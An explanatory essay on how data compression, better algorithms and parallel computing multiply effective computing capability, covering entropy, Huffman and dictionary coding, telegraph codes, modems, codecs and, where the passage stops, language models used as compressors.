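# How compression, better algorithms and parallel computing multiply what computers can do

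## What it means to multiply a computer's effective capability

A computer system's effective capability is what it achieves on a stated task at a stated quality. It depends on how fast the processors calculate and how fast the links carry data, but it can grow even if no part gets faster. Engineers can compress the data so that fewer bits have to travel, find an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem) that needs fewer steps, or share the work among many processors. Each method multiplies effective capability by a factor that depends a good deal on what one measures and the baseline one compares it with.

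### One job, timed

Suppose a laboratory has to send a 10-gigabyte data set to another site for a computer to analyse. The data set contains 80 billion bits (0s and 1s), and the link carries 100 million bits per second, so the transfer takes 800 seconds. The analysis needs 1.2 trillion operations, which are elementary steps such as adding or comparing two numbers. The computer's single processor performs a billion operations per second, so the analysis takes 1,200 seconds. The whole job takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

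A simple identity covers this job and most others:

time = work ÷ (speed of one processor × number of processors × share of them usefully employed) + time spent moving data

Work here is the number of operations. The share usefully employed is 1 when every processor is always advancing the job, and it drops when some wait for data or for each other. The identity assumes that the computer receives the whole data set before it starts. If it can start on the first part while the rest is still arriving, the total time is shorter than the sum.

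Dividing the time a job took before a change by the time it takes afterwards, for the same result, gives the speedup. Here is the laboratory's job under four different changes, each made alone:

| Change | Moving data (s) | Computing (s) | Total (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Link and processor both twice as fast | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Data compressed to a quarter of the size | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1.4 |
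| Algorithm with a tenth of the operations | 800 | 120 | 920 | 2.2 |
| Eight processors, 75% usefully employed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Fourfold compression makes the job only 1.4 times faster because it shortens the transfer but not the analysis. The speedup would be slightly smaller in practice, since compressing and decompressing the data also take operations. The tenfold better algorithm makes the job 2.2 times faster. Even if the receiving computer were infinitely fast, the transfer would still take 800 seconds, so improving the analysis alone can't make the job more than 2.5 times faster. Amdahl's law similarly limits the speedup of jobs that many processors can only partly share. Entropy, the lowest average number of bits per symbol that a lossless code can achieve, limits how far the 80 billion bits can shrink.

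### Bandwidth, latency and throughput

Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per second. Latency is the delay before the first bit or result arrives. A latency of a tenth of a second is negligible in a 10-gigabyte transfer but may be nearly the whole wait for a one-line query. Because compression reduces the number of bits sent and not the latency, it shortens large transfers considerably but short ones hardly at all.

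Bandwidth has also been much easier to improve than latency. Between 1978 and 2010, the bandwidth of Ethernet, the standard technology for local networks, rose 10,000-fold, from 10 million to 100 billion bits per second, while its latency fell only 30-fold, from 3,000 microseconds to 100. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, 2012), the opening chapter of a standard textbook Hennessy wrote with David Patterson, gives these figures and a rule of thumb that bandwidth grows by at least the square of the improvement in latency.

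Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, and it can rise without any single job getting faster. Hennessy contrasts a desktop user, who cares how soon one program ends, with an administrator at Amazon, who cares how many transactions the machines complete per hour. If the laboratory had eight data sets already on site, it could give one to each of eight processors and finish them all in about the time of one, raising throughput about eightfold. With only one data set, it would have to split the analysis into parts that run side by side to benefit from the extra processors. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes this as fairly difficult even for the most advanced programmers.

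### Peak speed and delivered speed

Scientific computing and AI mostly count work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. An AI model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP per second measures speed, and many writers confusingly shorten it to FLOPS.

Manufacturers can calculate a machine's peak rate by multiplication alone. Course slides from UC Riverside give the example of a server with two chips, nine cores (separate processors) on each chip, a clock of 2.9 billion cycles per second and 16 operations per core per cycle. Multiplying these gives about 836 billion FLOP per second.

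Such a machine can deliver far less than its peak rate. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), timed how long it took to multiply two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows. The job needs about 137 billion FLOP, so at the peak rate it would take a sixth of a second. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours. The same procedure took 2,387 seconds in Java and 1,156 in C. Reordering the loops so that the C program read memory in a better sequence cut the time to 178 seconds, and switching on the compiler's optimisations cut it to 55. This final version ran 385 times faster than the Python program, on the same hardware and with the same arithmetic, but still reached only 0.3% of the machine's peak rate. Much of the remaining gap arose because these versions used only one of the machine's eighteen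 cores.

Part of the rest is lost while the processor waits for data. The National Research Council noted that on most machines at the time, fetching a number from main memory took more than 100 times as long as one processor cycle. It also found that chips that could in principle complete four or six instructions per cycle averaged slightly more than one on many programs. The identity should therefore use the speed a processor sustains on the task at hand, since its specified speed is only an upper bound.

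### Faster, larger or better

Suppose a new method cuts the laboratory's computing time by a factor of 100. The laboratory can get the same answer from the same data set in a hundredth of the time, or keep the old running time and analyse more data. How much more depends on the method's time complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. If the steps grow in proportion to the input, the data set can be 100 times larger. If they grow with the square of the input, it can be 10 times larger. If every added item doubles the number of steps, the data set can have only six more items.

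An algorithm that does the same task 100 times as fast may therefore barely increase the size of the task a computer can handle. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a survey of 113 families of algorithms, measures improvement by how many more problems of the same size a given number of operations can solve. Measuring the growth in problem size would have required an assumption about how much computing power the user had. The survey also makes an exception that seems right. For an input of a billion items, it scores an improvement from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ steps as zero, because no computer could finish either algorithm, even though the ratio between them is astronomical.

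A better result from the same resources is harder to express as a multiple. Examples are a chess program that plays better on the same computer and a video that looks sharper at the same number of bits per second. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a summary of data up to 2013, reports gains in units that can't be compared with one another. Chess programs had gained around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, Go programs had gained about one stone a year (stones are the handicap a weaker player receives), and the largest number anyone had factored had grown by 5.5 digits a year. Faster machines contributed to all three gains.

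Researchers usually turn a gain in quality into a multiple by asking how much more computing the old method would have needed to reach the new result. In AI training, this multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one's performance. This approach assumes that the old method would eventually have reached the new result. If it would have levelled off short of that result, no finite multiple exists.

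### Holding the task, the quality and the baseline fixed

Speedups are easy to inflate. *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?* (2021) is by John Henning, an Oracle engineer and long-serving officer of the body that runs the main processor benchmarks, which are standard programs, or sets of programs, for timing machines. Henning describes a computer maker's 1985 performance summary in which two programs finished in zero seconds, which taken literally is an infinite speedup. The compiler had deleted their calculations because they served no purpose.

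The remedy was to hold the task constant. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which published its first benchmark suite in 1989, controls the source code, sets rules for running it and checks that each program produces acceptable answers. Henning considers checking the answers perhaps the most important step, since any program can be made fast if its answers don't have to be right. Hennessy argues that only the running time of real programs is a consistent and reliable measure, and that every proposed substitute has eventually led to misleading claims.

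Quality needs the same care when a method gives up some accuracy for speed. Sherry and Thompson avoid the problem by considering only algorithms that guarantee an exact solution. This keeps differences in accuracy out of their comparison, but it also excludes approximate methods, including many that people use every day.

The multiplier also depends on the baseline. In Schardl's timings, the plain C program is 18 times faster than Python but 2.1 times faster than Java, so a writer can make the same program look more impressive by comparing it with Python. The scale of the comparison can matter as much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which an AI model uses only part of its network on each piece of text. The design might cut the compute needed by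 a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so someone who tested it only on small models would think it a minor refinement.

### The hardware baseline

To judge whether a gain from compression, algorithms or parallel computing is large, one needs to compare it with the gain from faster components over the same years. The best-known measure of hardware progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. It is a poor measure of speed because, as Hennessy points out, the speed of each transistor improves more slowly than the number of transistors.

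Benchmark scores come closer to measuring effective capability. SPEC's original suite set the VAX 11/780, a 1978 minicomputer, at 1.0 and scored other machines as multiples of it. Florida State University's slides *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, which reproduce charts from the 2019 edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, give the growth in processor scores as about 22% a year until the mid-1980s, 52% from 1986, 23% from 2003, under 12% from 2011 and 3.5% from 2015. Performance doubled in about two years at the 52% rate, but would take twenty at 3.5%. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that because transistors are approaching their limits, further gains will have to come mainly from software, algorithms and hardware design.

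The baseline is uncertain because it depends on how performance is measured. The 2012 edition of Hennessy's textbook reports a 25,000-fold improvement in processors since 1978. Yet when Henning ran the original 1989 programs on one core of a 2021 server chip, the estimated score was 17,826, lower than the textbook's figure for chips a decade older. The textbook uses scaling factors to join successive versions of the benchmark, and its recent scores include some automatic sharing of work among cores, while Henning timed a single core on very old and rather small programs. When Henning ran copies on all 36 cores of two such chips, the throughput equaled that of over 400,000 VAXes. This was a bit more than 22 times the single-core score, compared with 36 times under perfect scaling.

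The baseline also reflects some software, because a benchmark score depends on the compiler as well as the chip. A claim that algorithms in some field beat hardware by a factor of two is therefore within the baseline's margin of error, but a factor of a thousand is not. The SPEC series also describes general-purpose processors, whereas AI developers train their models mostly on specialised chips, whose speed has followed a different course. For AI training, the natural baseline is training compute in FLOP.

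Chips are relatively easy to count, but AI forecasters who count only chips will underestimate progress if software is multiplying what each one can do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a company that bought no new chips for two years could match results that had earlier taken 36 times as much compute. The rate also matters to governments that hope to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous systems. Chips still matter to the forecast, and a shortage of them could slow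 software progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI capability as a product of both training compute and algorithms, and in their model spending on compute also contributes to algorithmic progress.

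## How compression speeds up communication

In the laboratory example, compression shrank the data to a quarter of their size. Real data may shrink far more or not at all, depending mostly on how predictable they are and whether the receiver needs an exact copy. Lossless compression lets the receiver rebuild the original bit for bit, as computer programs and bank records require. Lossy compression achieves the largest reductions by discarding detail that a listener or viewer will hardly miss.

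### Entropy and the limit on lossless compression

Data are compressible when some messages are likelier than others, because the sender can give short codes to the likely ones. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, worked out how much this can save. Suppose a source emits symbols one at a time, and symbol i has probability pᵢ whatever came before it. The source's entropy, in bits per symbol, is

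H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Each appearance of symbol i, which has probability pᵢ, counts for log₂(1/pᵢ) bits. A symbol that appears an eighth of the time therefore counts for 3 bits, and one that appears half the time counts for 1. The entropy is the average number of bits per symbol emitted. It is zero if the source always emits the same symbol, and with n possible symbols it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when all are equally likely.

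Shannon proved that if a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a channel carries C bits per second, a suitable code can send the source's symbols at an average rate as close as one likes to C/H per second, but no code can exceed that rate. The same channel can therefore carry symbols twice as fast from a source with half the entropy.

Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that gives every letter the same length needs 2 bits per letter, but the source's entropy is only ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. Shannon's code for this source assigns 0 to A, 10 to B, 110 to C and 111 to D, and averages exactly 1.75 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can read 0101100 as ABCA without gaps between the letters. On a channel of 1,000 bits per second, the code raises the rate from 500 letters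 per second to about 571.

That is a gain of only 14%, because the probabilities of the four letters are mildly uneven. If A had a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be 0.24 bits per letter, and a good code could carry about eight times as many letters as the 2-bit one.

Letters in real text also depend on their neighbours, which lowers the entropy further. After a q, a u is nearly certain. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting patterns up to about eight letters long. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If the person succeeds with half the letters missing, the redundancy must be above 50%. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would need 4.75 bits, so Shannon's estimate implies about 2.4 bits. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, and including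 longer patterns could lower the figure. In practice, the evidence comes from compressing real text. If a program can store a long text in 2 bits per character, then 2 bits are enough for text of that kind.

### How Huffman codes and dictionaries find the savings

David Huffman published a method in 1952 for building the best code that gives each symbol a whole number of bits. The method joins the two least probable symbols into a single item, whose probability is the sum of theirs, and repeats this with the remaining items until only one is left. With the four letters above, C and D join first to make an item of probability 1/4. This joins B to make an item of probability 1/2, which then joins A. The joins form a tree. Labelling the two branches at each fork 0 and 1, and reading the labels from the top of the tree down to each letter, gives A, B, C and D the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111.

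The average length matches the entropy exactly here only because every probability is a power of one half. If a source emits X 90% of the time and Y 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits per symbol, but a Huffman code must use a whole bit for each symbol and so saves nothing. Coding the symbols in pairs lowers the average to 0.65 bits per symbol, and coding them in threes lowers it to 0.53. Shannon showed that the excess over the entropy shrinks as the blocks get longer, but noted that nearly ideal coding generally requires a long delay at both ends. The table of codewords also doubles in size with each symbol added to the block. Arithmetic coding, a later method that most of the strongest compressors use, avoids the table by turning the entire message into one long binary fraction. Each symbol narrows the range in which the fraction lies. A likely symbol narrows it only slightly, so it adds only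 a fraction of a bit to the encoded message.

Dictionary methods, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced in 1977 and 1978, exploit repetition and don't need the table of probabilities that a Huffman code does. In the 1977 version, the encoder searches the text it has already processed for a passage that matches what comes next. When it finds one, it sends two numbers, the distance back to the passage and its length. The common program gzip searches the last 32 kilobytes this way and then applies Huffman codes to the numbers.

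The 1978 version builds an explicit list of phrases. *V.42bis and Other Ziv-Lempel Variants* (Thomborson, 1991) describes the form that modems adopted. The dictionary starts with every single character. The encoder repeatedly finds the longest phrase in the dictionary that matches the coming text, sends its number, and adds a new phrase made of that one plus the next character. Suppose the text is "the " four times over, or 16 characters. The encoder first sends t, h, e and the space separately, adding "th", "he", "e " and " t" to the dictionary as it goes. On the second round it can send "th" and "e " as single items, and on the third it can send "the". The whole text takes ten items. At 9 bits each, it shrinks from 128 bits to 90, and the savings grow as the phrases get longer. The sender doesn't need to transmit the dictionary, because the receiver can build an identical one from the items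 as they arrive.

### When compressing saves time

Compression takes time at both ends, and a fast enough link makes it a waste. Let S be the size of the data, B the bandwidth and r the compression ratio, which is the original size divided by the compressed size. Let c and d be the speeds of compression and decompression, both in original bytes per second. Compressing first is quicker if

S/c + S/(rB) + S/d < S/B

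A program might compress 100 megabytes of data by a factor of 4, working at 200 megabytes per second, and decompress it at 800 megabytes per second. A 10-megabit-per-second link carries 1.25 megabytes per second, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries 1,250 megabytes per second.

| Link | Sent as is (s) | Compress (s) | Send (s) | Decompress (s) | Total with compression (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
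| 10 megabits per second | 80 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.125 | 20.6 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.645 |

Compression makes the transfer 3.9 times faster on the slow link, close to the maximum of 4 set by the compression ratio, but about 8 times slower on the fast link. Setting the two sides of the test equal gives the break-even bandwidth, B = (1 − 1/r) ÷ (1/c + 1/d), which here is 120 megabytes per second, or a little under one gigabit per second.

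The test assumes that each stage waits for the previous one to finish. Many programs overlap the stages, so the slowest stage limits the overall speed. In this example, the break-even then rises to 1.6 gigabits per second, which is the compressor's speed. Splitting the data among several processors increases c and raises the break-even further. A publisher who compresses a file once and serves it a million times can leave S/c out of the test for each download, so slow compression with fast decompression may suit the publisher, though it would be a poor choice for a live conversation.

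### Telegraph codebooks

Long before Shannon, people compressed messages to save money. In *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*, a study of telegraph codes, the Columbia University computer scientist Bellovin reports that an early transatlantic telegram cost $100 for twenty words in 1866. Compilers of codes sold books that assigned a single word to a phrase or a whole sentence. In an 1896 travellers' code, GULLIBLE meant that Customs had seized the sender's baggage. A mining stockbroker's code of 1910 used REVERE for a 31-word apology explaining that the wires had been down and the firm would try to carry out the client's orders the next day.

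A ratio of 31 to 1 isn't typical, because most telegrams contained names, prices and phrases that the compiler hadn't foreseen. *Bentley's Complete Phrase Code* (Bentley, 1906) advertised a saving of at least 50%, or a ratio of at least 2 to 1. McVey (2002), in *telegraphese 2*, tried several codebooks on five sample messages and found large savings in words every time. Both savings are measured in words because telegraph companies charged by the word, and Bellovin notes that compilers came to measure their success in money instead of characters. International rules of 1903 defined a word as up to ten pronounceable letters, so compilers produced five-letter codes that customers could join in pairs. For example, MAGFD and YHFJU together stood for "Delivered in time to San Francisco". Joining them cut the bill from six words to one, though the number of characters fell only from 34 to 10.

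Shannon's measure helps separate the two effects. Bentley's book offered nearly a billion pairs of codes, and choosing one of them takes about 30 bits. At 2.4 bits per character, an ordinary English word with its space carries about 13 bits. A billed word in Bentley's code could therefore carry slightly more than twice as much as a plain one, which roughly fits the advertised minimum, but largely because it used all ten letters that the tariff allowed. Part of the codebooks' saving came from the companies' practice of charging by the word, and would have disappeared if they had charged by the letter.

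Removing redundancy also made errors more dangerous. Bellovin recounts how a wool dealer named Primrose sent a telegram containing the code word BAY, meaning "I have bought". The telegraph dropped or added a single dot, the agent read "buy", and Primrose lost $20,000 on unwanted wool. He then lost a lawsuit that reached the US Supreme Court in 1894. Compilers responded by putting some redundancy back. In the better books, any two code words differed in at least two letters, so one wrong letter produced a word that wasn't in the book. The essay *Codes* adds that the recipient could then usually work out the intended word, using a list of words sorted by their endings. Modern systems similarly compress a file and then add check digits to it.

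### Modems

A modem sends data over a telephone line as sound. The International Telecommunication Union's *V.42bis* standard (1990) put Lempel and Ziv's dictionary method inside the modem, so users gained speed without running compression software. Manufacturers commonly advertised compression of up to 4:1. The older MNP5 protocol could reach at most 2:1, according to HylaFAX's *Data Compression Protocols*.

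Thomborson measured how much V.42bis compressed real files, using code from a member of the group that drafted the standard. With a dictionary of 4,096 phrases, English essays shrank by a factor of 2.3, an executable program by 1.6 and Pascal source code by 3.2. With 512 phrases, the smallest dictionary the standard permits, the essays shrank by a factor of 1.8 and the Pascal code by 1.9. Thomborson deduced from the memory in a typical modem that it probably held dictionaries of 2,048 phrases, which would have given ratios between these. The standard also allowed modems that did not compress the data they sent.

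The cable between the computer and the modem also limited the gain from compression. The telephone link carried about 1,060 characters per second after overheads. With English text compressed 2.3:1, it could have delivered more than 2,400 characters per second, but a standard serial port passed at most 1,920, which capped the speedup at a factor of 1.8. A magazine tester got 3,440 characters per second from a highly compressible file by running the port at twice its specified speed. Thomborson's own terminals could display only about 1,000 characters per second, so compression gave no speedup there.

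The last dial-up modems used V.44, a successor to V.42bis. ITWissen.info's *V.44*, an undated glossary entry, gives a compression ratio of about 6:1 for web browsing and an improvement over V.42bis of 10% to 120%, depending on the use. Even a 6:1 ratio is small compared with the increase in the modems' own speed, from 300 bits per second in the 1960s to 56,000 in the late 1990s, a factor of nearly 190.

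### Text compressors from gzip to the record holders

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* is the best long-running record of lossless compression. It ranks more than 200 programs by how well they compress a single file, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. The result includes the size of the decompression program, so hiding the text inside the program gives no advantage. The table gives some of the results as of March 2026.

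| Program | Total size (MB) | Compression ratio | Time to compress | Time to decompress | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compress | 425 | 2.4 | 103 s | 70 s | 2 |
| gzip | 323 | 3.1 | 101 s | 17 s | 2 |
| bzip2 | 254 | 3.9 | 379 s | 129 s | 8 |
| zstd (an early version) | 216 | 4.6 | 701 s | 2 s | 792 |
| xz | 197 | 5.1 | 1.6 hours | 20 s | 6,000 |
| bsc | 164 | 6.1 | 23 s | 8 s | 5,000 |
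| cmix | 108 | 9.2 | 7.2 days | 7.4 days | 30,950 |
| nncp | 107 | 9.3 | 2.8 days | 2.8 days | 7,600 |

Contributors timed the programs on different machines over about twenty years, so only large differences in time mean much, but compressed sizes don't depend on the machine. xz's advantage over gzip comes partly from using more memory, since it could look for repeats up to a gigabyte back, while gzip looks back 32 kilobytes. The two leading programs predict each piece of text from everything before it (nncp uses a neural network) and use few bits when the prediction is good. They decompress as slowly as they compress because the receiver has to repeat every prediction.

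The leader, nncp, produces a file a third the size of gzip's, but at present speeds that gain is almost worthless for speeding up communication. In the benchmark, nncp takes about 480,000 seconds longer than gzip to compress and decompress the file, and saves 215 megabytes of transfer. By the timing test, it therefore delivers the file sooner only over a link slower than about 3,600 bits per second, which was slow for a modem even in 1990. xz is more useful to someone downloading a file that has already been compressed. It takes 3 seconds longer than gzip to unpack the file, but the download is 125 megabytes smaller, so on these timings xz is faster over any link below about 330 megabits per second.

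The best compression programs have also improved slowly. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, pays for improvements on the same file because he believes that compressing well is closely related to intelligence. The rules allow programs about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page shows the record size falling from 116.7 megabytes in July 2019 to 110.8 in September 2024, in four steps of between 1% and 1.6%. That is about 1% a year, slower than even the 3.5% a year at which processor scores grew after 2015. On the 100-megabyte file that the prize used earlier, the record size fell by 17% between 2006 and 2017.

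Some of these small gains may not carry over to other texts. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are overfitted, or tuned to the peculiarities of the test file. Fixed benchmarks encourage such tuning, and a little of it could be enough to produce a 1% winning margin.

It is harder to tell how close the programs are to the true limit. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, cites Shannon's 1950 estimate of about 1 bit per character for written English. The leader stores the Wikipedia file in 0.86 bits per character, but this doesn't refute Shannon, because the file is full of web markup and other formulaic text that is easier to predict than prose. Still, the result suggests that little is left to gain. Doubling the current ratio would mean storing the file in 0.43 bits per character, and nothing in the past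 twenty years of results suggests that programs are heading there.

### Lossy compression of speech and music

Shannon's paper also mentions savings that depend on "the nature of the final destination of the information". If the destination is a human ear or eye, the sender can leave out whatever it won't notice. A method designed for photographs can therefore save much more than a general one. In Bellovin's informal experiments, high-quality files in JPEG, the usual lossy format for photographs, were 30–40% smaller than the raw camera files, while a simple Lempel-Ziv program, which is a general method, saved at most 5%. JPEG saves much more at lower quality.

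Most lossy codecs (a codec is a matched pair of encoder and decoder) follow similar steps. The encoder either predicts the signal from what it has already sent and keeps only the difference, or splits the signal into frequencies. It then rounds the resulting numbers, more coarsely where people are less sensitive to errors. Rounding is the step that loses information, and it turns many of the numbers into zeros. A lossless code such as Huffman's then compresses the result.

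Digital telephone networks measure sound 8,000 times a second and store each measurement in 8 bits, for a total of 64,000 bits per second. A 1984 standard halved this by sending the difference between each measurement and a prediction from the previous ones. The G.729 standard of 1996 cut the rate to 8,000 bits per second, an eighth of the original, by using a model of the human voice. Its encoder sends settings for a filter that imitates the throat and mouth, plus the number of an entry in a codebook of short sound patterns, which the receiver also has. Listeners rated it about as good as the 1984 standard for clear speech. It handles music badly because it models the voice. It also has to collect 15 milliseconds of sound before encoding, while the original system worked on one measurement at a time.

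Neural networks have since improved audio compression further. In listening tests in 2021, Google's SoundStream codec at 3,000 bits per second scored higher than Opus, a widely used codec from 2012, at 12,000 bits per second.

Music is harder to compress than speech because an encoder can't assume the sound is a human voice. A compact disc stores 1.41 million bits per second of stereo sound, and lossless programs typically reduce this only to between half and two thirds. MP3, which became a standard in 1993, exploits masking, the ear's failure to hear a quiet sound next to a loud one of similar pitch. At 128,000 bits per second, the rate that made it popular, its compression ratio is 11. Careful listeners can hear the difference on some recordings at that rate, so the ratio without audible loss is lower. MP3's successor, AAC, scored about as well at 96,000 bits per second, a ratio of nearly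 15, in tests that the MPEG standards group ran in 1998.

### Video and the price of each halving

An uncompressed high-definition video with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 30 pictures a second and an average of 12 bits per pixel takes 746 million bits per second. Successive pictures are mostly alike, so the encoder divides each picture into blocks, finds a similar block in a picture it has already sent, and transmits the displacement between the two blocks together with a rounded version of the remaining difference. With the H.264 standard of 2003, a streaming service can send such a video at about 5 million bits per second, roughly 150 times less than the uncompressed rate.

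Each new generation of the main international video standards was meant to halve the bit rate at equal quality. H.264 roughly did so compared with MPEG-2, the 1995 standard used by DVDs and early digital television. HEVC followed in 2013 and VVC in 2020. In formal viewing tests, HEVC reduced the bit rate by an average of 59% compared with H.264, from 52% for small pictures to 64% for ultra-high definition, and VVC reduced it by a further 40% to 50%. Three halvings in 25 years amount to an eightfold improvement, or about 9% a year. That is much faster than text compression has improved lately, but far slower than the 52% a year at which processors improved for part of that time.

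The newest codecs bring smaller gains. In September 2025 the Alliance for Open Media, a group of companies that includes Google and Netflix, announced AV2, the successor to its 2018 codec AV1. In the group's own tests, AV2 saved around 30% of AV1's bit rate. The experts behind VVC have been developing experimental software for its successor. This software saves about a quarter of VVC's bit rate but takes several times as long to encode and decode video.

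All of these percentages depend on what counts as equal quality. The most direct way to measure quality is to have people watch or listen under controlled conditions and score what they perceive, usually from 1 to 5. This is slow and expensive, so engineers mostly use formulas. The oldest, PSNR, measures the average error per pixel. A newer one, VMAF, combines several measurements using a model that Netflix trained to match viewers' scores. To compare two codecs, engineers encode the same clips with both at several bit rates, plot quality against bit rate, and average the difference in bit rate between the two curves at equal quality. The result can change with the way quality is measured. HEVC's advantage was noticeably larger in viewing tests than in PSNR calculations, and AV2's is slightly larger by VMAF than by PSNR. The result also changes with the clips and with how much time each encoder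 spends on compression. Giving the new encoder more time than the old one exaggerates the new standard's advantage.

A new standard mainly gives the encoder more options to search. VVC lets the encoder cut a picture into blocks of many more shapes than HEVC does and predict each block in more ways, and the encoder looks for the combination that needs the fewest bits for a given quality. VVC's reference encoder takes roughly eight to ten times as long as HEVC's, while its decoder takes less than twice as long. Most commercial encoders skip much of the search and save fewer bits as a result. A service that encodes a film once for millions of viewers can run the full search, but a phone on a video call has to finish each picture in about a thirtieth of a second on battery power, so it gets less compression from the same standard.

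### Data that won't shrink, and what the receiver must already hold

A well-compressed file looks random, and compressing it again removes almost nothing. No lossless method can shorten every file, because there are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files to represent them. Any given method can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by 10 bits or more. Useful data compress only because they have regular patterns, which most possible files lack. Most of what people now send over the internet is video, sound and images that a codec has already compressed, so a general-purpose compressor on the link saves little. Encryption also makes data look random, so senders compress data before encrypting it.

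When data would not compress, V.42bis modems could switch into a "transparent mode" that sent it uncompressed. The modem still had to mark the occasional character that looked like its own switching signal, but Thomborson calculated that this would make random data grow by only about one part in 256.

Compression also relies on the sender and receiver sharing something in advance. A telegram in code was useless to a recipient without the codebook, which could cost $5 in the 1890s. Shannon's extreme example is a machine that sends the digits of π. Its entropy is zero, so no channel is needed if the receiver builds a second machine to calculate the same digits. The information has moved into the receiver's equipment, so measuring the channel doesn't count it.

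A larger compression model is worthwhile only if the two ends will send enough data for the savings to exceed the model's added size. A recent Hutter Prize submission, *cmix-obias*, includes 23,002 bytes of neural-network settings that its developer trained in advance, and these have to save more than their own size on a billion bytes of text. The essay *hutter prize* calculates that adding a terabyte to a model to save 0.01 bits per byte of text breaks even only after about 800 terabytes of text. To receive a single gigabyte of text, the recipient would have to download a thousand times that amount in model data.

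## Language models as compressors

The strongest programs in Mahoney's text-compression benchmark predict each piece of text from everything before it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, does the same on a far larger scale. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its average prediction error, measured in bits, is the number of bits per token it would need to store the text. AI companies therefore know how well each of their models compresses, and in late 2026 two companies published their figures.

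### From predictions to bits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress text. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share belonging to the token that actually comes next, then divides that smaller range using the model's next set of probabilities. It repeats this until the end of the text, then outputs a binary fraction within the final range.

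Suppose the text is "The cat sat". The model gives "The" a probability of 1/4 at the start, "cat" a probability of 1/2 after "The", and "sat" a probability of 1/8 after "The cat".

| Token | Probability | Range after this token | Width of range | Bits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 1/2 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 1/8 | 1 |
| sat | 1/8 | 0.609375 to 0.625 | 1/64 | 3 |

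The shares within each range can be in any order, as long as the encoder and receiver use the same one. Every binary fraction that begins 0.100111 lies in the final range, so the encoder sends the six bits 100111. The receiver runs an identical model, which produces the same probabilities for the first token. The fraction falls in the share for "The", so the receiver outputs "The", feeds it to the model, and repeats the process for the next token.

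The width of the final range is the product of the three probabilities, and pointing to a range of width w takes about log₂(1/w) bits. Since logarithms turn products into sums, a token with probability p adds −log₂(p) bits. Rounding adds at most about two bits to the whole message, however long it is. If the model had given "sat" a probability of 1/2, the text would have taken four bits. If it had given equal probabilities to 50,000 tokens at every step, the text would have taken 47 bits.

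The average cost per token over a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, L is in bits, and it equals 2 in the example. AI researchers use natural logarithms and call the result log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation as taking the negative natural log of the probability the model gave each actual next token, then averaging. Dividing the average by 0.693 converts it to bits.

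Pretraining adjusts the model to minimize this average, so training a predictor is the same process as training a compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist starts from this equivalence and argues that progress in training compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is also the lower limit on the average length of any lossless code.

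### Compressing text, images and audio

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the equivalence in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They attached an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and compressed a gigabyte each of text, images and recorded speech. The text was the same billion bytes of Wikipedia that Mahoney uses. They turned small greyscale patches of the images into strings of bytes, gave these to the model as if they were characters, and treated the speech similarly. Chinchilla could process only a short stretch at once, so they split all the data into 2,048-byte pieces.

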